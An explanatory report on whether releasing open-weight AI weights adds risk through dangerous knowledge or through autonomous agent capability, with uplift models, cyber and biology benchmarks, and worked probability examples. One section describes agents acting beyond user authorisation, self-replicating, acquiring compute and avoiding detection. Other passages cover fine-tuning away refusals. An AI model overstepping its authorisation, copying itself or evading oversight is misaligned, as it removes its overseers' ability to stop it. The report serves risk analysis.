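# Open-weight AI models: does the marginal risk come from what they know or from what they can do on their own?

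## What is the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is a general-purpose model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), where the operator can monitor their use and block their access. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released prominent open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed.

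The *marginal risk* of releasing a model's weights is the danger the release adds to what already exists. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about how large it is and about where it would come from. A model may hold knowledge that helps a person cause severe harm. It may also be able to carry out long tasks with little human help, so the person needs less skill. Either property adds risk only to the extent that the release changes what people can already do.

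### What a developer gives up

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a model responds to its input. Training is very resource-intensive, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, but anyone who obtains the weights gets the trained model without repeating that process. Open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to rebuild it, whereas most open-weight developers don't release their training data. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

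The developer of a closed model can log requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it, correct a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls over downloaded copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers do not by default see what people do with a downloaded model, and a person running it privately has no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Distribution sites can take the file down, but existing copies keep working and users can share them.

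Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem, because users can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. (Closed models share some of this weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them.) Licences are also a poor safeguard, because criminals can ignore them. The licence of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes.

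### Open-weight models in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model of late 2026 on most general measures. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model through its own servers from 23 October and then put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its general index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

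A single strong model can make open-weight models as a group look closer to the frontier than they are, so the average lag is more informative. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are rather uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April, has a confidence interval of 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's interval of 155 to 166. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average lag, from October 2025, was three months. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

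Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, has a newer general figure. For each open-weight release, he finds the earliest public closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two. Most lags fall between two and six months, according to the December 2026 summary in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. All of these lags may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. However, the outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

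Someone who has a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a much smaller model than Moonshot's, needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. For Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Mozilla suggests 64 or more accelerator chips. People can rent hardware or use a hosting company, but a company that hosts a particular model knows which model it is serving and could monitor its customers. Hosts may therefore retain some of the control over the largest models that developers lose by releasing the weights. That control probably doesn't last long at any given level of capability, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

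Open weights have benefits. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps sensitive data in-house and can keep the same version indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues also list competition, innovation, a wider say in what counts as acceptable model behaviour, and scientific research, though they caution that some research needs the training data as well. Defenders benefit too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic in the same article replied that hospitals cannot adapt within a week the way attackers do.

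### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Absolute risk* is the total expected harm from a capability being available, regardless of what was available before.

Absolute and marginal risk can differ widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 200 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. Expected harm is $20 million a year. If releasing a model's weights raises the number of attempts to 220 and the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm rises to $33 million. The absolute risk is then $33 million a year, and the marginal risk is the $13 million increase. The model's knowledge would mainly raise the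 success rate of people who were going to try anyway. Its autonomy could also raise the number of attempts, because one person can run many copies of a model. Marginal risk can also be negative, if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

Nobody has numbers like these for most real threats. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for reasoning about marginal risk without such numbers. They adapted the steps from how computer-security specialists analyse threats, and they work through two examples.

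| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexualised images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers need only one flaw and have long had automated tools to find it | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
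| Existing defences | Layered security, payments to people who report flaws, defenders' own searches | Online platforms remove images, but the software has spread widely |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open models | Users adapt open models to depict specific people, with several documented incidents |
| Ease of defending against the addition | Defenders can use the same models to test software and analyse malware | Hard: many of the models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can act against specialised versions |
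| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing older models even if newer ones have robust safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first example and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In their view, those six could not on their own show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

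The low rating for software flaws is now less reliable than the steps themselves. It dates from February 2024 and rests partly on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. It should not be applied to late 2026 without a new analysis, because Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

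Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not compare risks with benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also limit it to intentional misuse and set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. This limit matters a good deal for autonomy. *Loss of control* means harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop. It needs no malicious actor, so an analysis that starts from an attacker will tend to miss it.

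### How the baseline changes the answer

The second term of the formula, expected harm without the release, depends on the *baseline*, meaning what a malicious actor could already use. People who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about its marginal risk because they assume different baselines.

Web search is the most common baseline. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but that the same information is publicly available on the internet. Compared with web search, a model's knowledge adds risk only when it helps more than a search would, for instance by explaining a difficult passage or working out why an experiment failed. Autonomy adds much more risk by the same comparison, because a search engine doesn't carry out any steps for the user, although older attack software does automate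 some.

With a closed model as the baseline, the difference in capability nearly disappears. The remaining risk comes from losing the ability to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model, and its size depends on how well those controls worked. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well, because users have found ways around the safeguards of closed models too. In the invented example, if misuse of a poorly guarded closed model had already raised expected harm to $30 million, the open release would add only $3 million, compared with close to the full $13 million if the controls stopped nearly all misuse.

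The third possible baseline is the best earlier open-weight model, and the estimate of marginal risk can depend heavily on which model that is. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's scores on an in-house test in which models try to exploit real software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, a large jump from the 33.3% scored by Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that was already available, scored 85.7%. If these scores are right, and nobody outside Moonshot has checked them, the release gave little extra help with exploiting software flaws to an attacker who could already run V4.1-Flash.

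The sensible baseline for a decision about a single release is everything an attacker could use on that day, including earlier open models and closed models with whatever safeguards they have. But this baseline rises with every release, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Knowledge and autonomy

*Dangerous knowledge* means facts, explanations and troubleshooting advice in a model that could help a person cause severe harm. *Autonomy* is a model's capacity to plan and carry out many steps that depend on one another, using tools, with little or no human help. To use that capacity, someone connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop, which makes it an *agent*.

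A model can score high on tests of knowledge and low on tests of autonomous work, partly because errors build up over a long task. A knowledge test usually scores one answer at a time, so a model that is right 95% of the time does very well. If a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right, 95% accuracy per step gives it less than a 1% chance of finishing. At 99% per step, the chance is about 37%. Real agents have better odds than this because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes, a skill that knowledge tests barely measure.

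Comparisons between open and closed models show the same split. Mozilla found in July 2026 that open models matched or nearly matched closed models in general knowledge but still trailed them in complex agentic tasks, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar split within cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must chain many steps to complete an attack.

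Conversely, a developer could leave virology papers out of the training data and still produce a very capable software agent. Autonomy can also grow without a new base model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. By the company's own figures, this brought K3.1 Pro to 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. K3's weights were already public, so another group with enough computing power could in principle have attempted similar training. An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to include both what the model can do at release and what others might later build from the weights.

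## How does a model's knowledge lead to harm, and how does its autonomy?

A model's knowledge leads to harm when a person uses it. In the usual example, biological weapons, a person asks questions, understands the answers, acquires materials and acts, and the model helps the person do better at some of those steps. Autonomy leads to harm more directly. In a network intrusion, a person supplies a goal, some form of access and computing power, and an agent can carry out the steps itself.

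### Knowledge: advising a person who does the work

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, to design, build and test a pathogen or toxin, and to turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra sees technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole pathway.

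*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the pathway into six stages (ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification) and concludes that language models can assist in all of them. Their help is worth more in ideation and design, which are mostly intellectual work, than in the build stage, where the main barrier is often carrying out the laboratory work. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the boundary between intellectual and laboratory work the "Planning-to-Physical transition". Beyond it, a chatbot can suggest why an experiment failed, but a person has to repeat the experiment.

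Getting dangerous materials is a separate obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes restricted access to them as a key defence, though people can sometimes get around it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, there were no credible claims that AI models had suggested previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. The models mainly made existing steps easier or opened them to more people.

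The effect of making some steps easier depends on how many hard ones remain. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple mathematical model to study this. It assumes that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power. In the model, the perpetrator of an attack would probably be a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, this can quickly shift to a weak one.

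A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 unskilled people each have a 30% chance of passing any step, and 10 expert groups each have a 90% chance. If everyone tries a seven-step chain once, the unskilled people average 2.2 successes in total and the expert groups 4.8. With four steps, the unskilled people average 81 and the expert groups 6.6.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors, so advice about steps that were already easy adds little. Researchers disagree about how to apply this. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates that ESM3, a specialised model for designing proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain, in effect shortening it. Other researchers count a tool as a meaningful contribution only if it affects the chain on its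 own. The paper acknowledges that its estimate is a subjective judgement, and the estimate would mean much less if the hardest step were among the other three.

### Autonomy: doing the work for a person

Every step of a network intrusion can take place on computers, so an agent can move from planning to execution without any physical work. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. An attacker who lacks the time or skill to do this can leave much of it to the agent.

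Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack. They started from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving between machines. For each type of attack they selected the relevant tactics and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one. The chance of a successful attack is therefore a product, in which each probability is conditional on success at the previous step. The expected harm per year is then:

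expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues call a rise in an attempt's chance of success *efficacy uplift* and a rise in the number of attempts *volume uplift*. Knowledge mainly provides efficacy uplift, although it can also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Autonomy can provide both kinds of uplift.

Autonomy can also improve the odds that a single step succeeds. Murray and colleagues distinguish between steps where an attacker can try every available technique and steps where the attacker can try only one. Suppose two techniques each work 20% of the time, independently. An attacker with time for only one has a 20% chance of success. If an agent frees up time to try both, the chance rises to 36%.

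However, multiplying the probabilities of each step can give a badly wrong estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplied its estimates for the steps of one type of intrusion and got an 8.4% chance that the whole attack would succeed. Evidence from a cyber range suggested 60% for an attacker using a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. Multiplication is valid as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. People estimating a single step may imagine only one try, while an agent can go back and try something else. The cyber range may also be easier than a real network.

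### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. A person attempts a harmful project with four steps: asking the right questions (0.5), understanding the answers well enough to use them (0.2), acquiring materials (0.5) and carrying out the plan (0.4). The chance that one attempt succeeds is:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%

A new open-weight model gives better explanations, which raises the probability of completing the second step from 0.2 to 0.4 and doubles the overall chance of success to 4%. But if an earlier open model had already raised that probability to 0.35, the person's chance of success was 3.5% before the release, and the new model adds only half a percentage point. Even perfect advice on the first two steps could not raise the chance above 20%, because the probabilities of the last two steps multiply to 0.2.

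Now suppose an agent carries out a four-step computer attack with the same overall odds and can try again when it fails. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the standard formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64% if each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and about 87% if each has a 4% chance. The average number of successes rises from one to two. The average is more useful for assessing crimes such as ransomware, where each additional victim adds damage. For a catastrophe that would be unacceptable even once, the chance of at least one success matters more.

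The 64% and 87% figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody detects them. The table shows the results under less generous assumptions, again with invented numbers.

| Assumption | 2% average chance per attempt | 4% average chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 4% |
| 50 independent attempts, no detection | 64% | 87% |
| 50 attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 | 16% | 29% |
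| 50 attempts on one target, when half of all targets are impossible and the rest are twice as easy | 44% | 49% |
| Up to 50 attempts, with a 5% chance after each failure that defenders stop the attacker | 28% | 45% |

Attempts are correlated because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that replaces *k* attempts with k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) effective attempts, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes. With 50 attempts and a correlation of 0.1, that leaves about 8.5. Shah and colleagues call the formula crude, but even a weak correlation clearly removes most of the benefit of retrying. According to the paper, training a model to succeed on its first attempt can also make its attempts more alike. People who have the weights can try to reverse this. In *UpSkill*, training two small open-weight models to vary their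 approach to school maths problems improved their results over several attempts by about 3%, but a third model got worse.

Targets also differ in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues found that repeated attempts at any single problem quickly raise the chance of solving it, but that the average success rate across many problems improves much more slowly, because a few problems are nearly impossible. An attacker who needs to break into one particular organisation may be stuck with an impossible target, but one who will accept any victim can spread 50 attempts over 50 randomly chosen targets, which brings the chance of at least one success back up to 64%.

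Repeated hacking attempts are more likely to be detected on a live system than on an attacker's private machine. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They argued that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Newer models need fewer attempts, but the difference between private and live systems remains.

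### Who gains, and what still limits the harm

A model's knowledge should help unskilled people most, because they have the most to learn, while its autonomy should be especially useful to skilled groups that are short of labour. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI make a similar distinction. In biology, they follow the company's rule that a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In cybersecurity, they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and scale up their operations.

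This is less certain for cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helps either weaker or stronger attackers more. With the best models of late 2025, the largest increase in risk came from amateurs sending phishing emails. An agent that could complete a whole intrusion would also help someone with no skill. However, human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine attack types. The comparison across all nine relies on a language model playing several experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

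Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone laboratory materials or hands-on skill, so the need for both still limits harm in biology. (A later section examines how far advice can replace hands-on skill.) Network intrusion is limited instead by computing power and the risk of detection. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change in any of their nine models. In the simulated experts' explanations, more attempts would raise the risk of being caught and require more infrastructure. Their estimates may have been too low, since in the one attack type that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attempts were up to 70% lower.

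The two kinds of harm also require different defences. Guerra describes four layers of defence against a biological attack: managing access to information, keeping materials from attackers (for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA), detecting misuse early, and responding quickly and identifying who was responsible. An open-weight release mainly weakens the first layer. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme. If the lone actor can remove the safeguards, the other three layers have to compensate.

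Network defenders have no equally good place to screen attackers, because an intrusion does not require an order from a specialised supplier. The nearest equivalent is rented computing power, and an attacker with a small model or stolen access may not need to rent any. Defenders therefore have to do most of their work at the target, fixing flaws, watching for suspicious activity and limiting how far an intruder can move, and they can use AI for this too. Murray and colleagues leave AI-driven improvements in defence out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, so their estimates could be too high if defenders catch up.

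### Why knowledge and autonomy overlap

An agent with a web browser can look up facts that are missing from its weights. Wallace and colleagues tested this with *malicious fine-tuning*, which means training a model further to find out how harmful it could become. They trained gpt-oss to answer biology questions using a browser and to stop refusing requests. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to browsing and the removal of refusals. Some of the apparent biological knowledge was therefore an ability to find and use information.

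The same experiment had a different result in cybersecurity, where the browser turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with knowledge of hacking. The model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches. This suggests that in August 2025, a lack of general skill at long tasks limited gpt-oss more than a lack of specialist knowledge did. Expertise is still necessary, since an agent that cannot tell which flaws are promising will waste its attempts. A lack of expertise could become the main limit once an agent has mastered the general skills.

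AI agents could also come to do more biological work on their own. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers are connecting chatbots and agents to biological design tools, so users can request designs in plain language. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) identifies automated and cloud-based laboratories as a high-risk scenario because they could link separate steps of chemical work. If an agent could order an experiment, read the results and order the next one, the user would need less hands-on skill. The laboratory would still have to accept the agent's orders, so its screening would become more important.

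This overlap makes it hard to say how much of the total risk comes from each source. Murray and colleagues attribute changes in risk to individual factors by comparing the logarithms of their increases, which works because the factors multiply. In the worked example, going from one attempt with a 2% chance of success to 50 attempts with a 4% chance each multiplies the average number of successes by 100. The higher success rate accounts for about 15% of that increase (log 2 / log 100), and the extra attempts account for the rest. In a biological project that allows only one attempt, the higher success rate accounts for all of the increase. But separating attempts from success rates only roughly separates autonomy from knowledge, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes has a higher success rate without knowing more about the subject.

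### Harm without a malicious user

An agent can also cause harm that nobody intends. While doing an ordinary task, it may get past an obstacle in a way the user did not authorise. Whether this becomes serious depends on what the agent can access, how capable it is, and whether someone notices in time to stop it. This is a separate path to loss of control, and knowledge alone cannot produce it, because a model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answers.

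*Self-replication* is the most discussed version. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, its code and the software it runs on, on other machines without human supervision. An ordinary task can give an agent a reason to do this. If an operator asks an agent to keep a busy service running, for example, starting more copies may be effective. The copies could then take up computing resources, disrupt other services or avoid detection.

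Lasting replication requires several difficult steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures. Monitoring API calls or shutting down servers would be ineffective against a system that could do all of this reliably. The developer of an open-weight model already lacks these controls over downloaded copies.

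*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes an agent that replicates on its own initiative from an AI worm that a person releases deliberately. Releasing a worm is malicious use, even if its creator later loses control of it. An agent acting on its own faces additional barriers, because it has to copy or recreate its weights and find hardware that can run them. Open weights remove the first barrier, since the agent can download them. Finding hardware remains a serious obstacle for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, but much less of one for small models.

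Harm from a model's autonomy depends on how many agents people run for ordinary purposes, how often those agents take a dangerous action nobody asked for, and how often someone stops them, so the number of malicious people does not limit it. If one run in a million led to a serious unauthorised attempt, 100 million ordinary runs would produce 100 attempts. Releasing a model's weights adds to this harm only if it leads to more runs, makes such actions more frequent or more capable, or lets people run agents with less supervision than a closed model's developer would provide.

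## How much dangerous knowledge do open-weight models hold?

By mid-2026, the best open-weight models answered general science questions almost as well as the best closed ones. There is less evidence about dangerous biology, but RAND and the safety nonprofit SaferAI both tested open-weight models on biology and found them comparable with closed models or a few months behind.

Testing a model's dangerous knowledge thoroughly requires writing much of that knowledge down, so evaluators mostly use safer questions on related subjects. The results depend heavily on the kind of question.

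### How evaluators test knowledge

The simplest tests are multiple-choice. The best known is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 70% means it knows 60% of the answers. These tests are easy to run and mark, but recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and a model can often rule out the wrong options without knowing the right one. A high score shows broad recall of a field, but not that the model could work out why an experiment failed.

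Human baselines on such tests need careful interpretation. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. It contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The gap between experts and non-experts therefore comes partly from how the test's creators chose the questions.

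SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety to measure how well models troubleshoot laboratory problems. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on such tests, describes 322 questions about laboratory situations, often with an image, that ask the model what went wrong or what to do next. The test's creators looked for knowledge that matters in the laboratory and is hard to find through a web search, and other experts reviewed the questions. Some questions are meant to capture *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people usually learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

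Three dozen leading virologists took portions of the test and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models in spring 2026 scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* suggested, based on results like these, that AI had surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge.

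That conclusion is reasonable if "knowledge" means the ability to answer written questions. But leading virologists average only 22% on the test and can still do laboratory work, so the test must leave out much of what that work requires. Its breadth also favours models, which are trained on text about nearly every method, while a virologist specialises in a few.

The way a test is marked can also make a moderate difference in knowledge look very large. Some SecureBio tests use a multiple-response format, in which a model has to select all the correct answers. Suppose each question has five statements to judge and gives no credit for a partly correct answer. A person who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would score 22%, while a model that is right 90% of the time would score 59%.

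Scores on different versions of a test are not interchangeable either. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what AI companies disclose, lists a developer that used the virology test without its images. That version does not test the visual skills the full test covers, such as recognising a problem from a photograph.

The same developer used BioLP-Bench, in which a model has to find a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol. This is closer to practical work than a recall test is, because finding the mistake requires understanding what each step is for. It is still easier than real troubleshooting, because the model is told that there is a mistake and given the whole procedure. A beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything is wrong, or may describe what they did inaccurately.

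Tests that require long written answers come closest to what a person would ask a model for. An evaluator requests a full set of instructions and marks it against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried automating the marking, using common laboratory procedures. They found that a language model could provide relevant step-by-step instructions, but that they needed to study the automated marker's accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions. Their rubrics were poor at capturing the order of steps and clarity. This is a serious limitation because an answer can contain every point on a rubric and still fail if two steps are the wrong way round.

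Fluent writing makes these answers harder to judge. Steph Guerra said in her RAND interview that models she had tested a few years earlier very confidently gave creative and useful answers about biological attacks. But confident answers can still be wrong. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a laboratory trial and found that models frequently gave beginners incorrect advice.

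### Results for open-weight models

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai released in June 2026, allows a direct comparison between open and closed models. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers. It tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters would not hide what the models could do. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

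| Test | Content | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| CTF-Archive | Difficult hacking exercises | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known software flaws | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

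On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.1 points below GPT-5.5. The standard errors are 2.0 points for GLM-5.2 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5, so the 4.1-point gap could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5, and the standard errors are around one point, so the gaps there are too large to plausibly be chance. Open-weight models therefore seem to have come closer to closed ones in scientific knowledge than in carrying out attacks.

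On each science test, GLM-5.2 scored about one percentage point higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that was already available. That difference is well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 may know a great deal that could help an attacker, but its release probably added little scientific knowledge to what open-weight models already offered.

These science tests cover general knowledge, so a model could do well on them while knowing little about dangerous pathogens. Two other evaluations tested biology more directly. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

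Both findings are reported without exact figures, so "comparable" could mean a difference of 2 points or 15. They are still useful because they concern the relevant subject and agree with the general science scores. CAISI's estimates of the lag are also similar to SaferAI's. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall capabilities and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber capabilities.

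Concern about open models' knowledge of biology goes back to at least July 2025, when *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory, could not rule out elevated biological and chemical risk for most of the models it covered. This does not establish that those models are dangerous, because the available tests may not have been good enough to show that they are safe.

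Kimi K3 is a stronger model than GLM-5.2, but its main government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), focused on hacking rather than biology. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), a small independent audit, included dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

Agarwal tested K3 in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and a content filter active. In the other, an outside company hosted the published weights with reasoning off and no filter. The second set-up is closer to what an attacker would have, but an attacker would also turn reasoning on. Because the set-ups differ in both reasoning and filtering, a difference between their scores could come from either or both. The closed models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were well behind the frontier by August 2026, so the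 audit cannot show how close K3 was to the best closed models.

### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, even those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Such tests nearly always leave out many complications of real work, so Epoch AI finds it hard to say what saturation implies for the risk.

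*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, shows why saturation can make two models look more alike than they are. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. CAISI uses a scale on which 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In a simple version of the method:

odds of a correct answer = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

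If one model is 200 points more capable than another, its odds of answering a question correctly are about 3.2 times as high. On a test where the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one scores about 98%, a difference that is easy to miss. On a harder test where the weaker model scores 20%, the stronger one scores about 44%.

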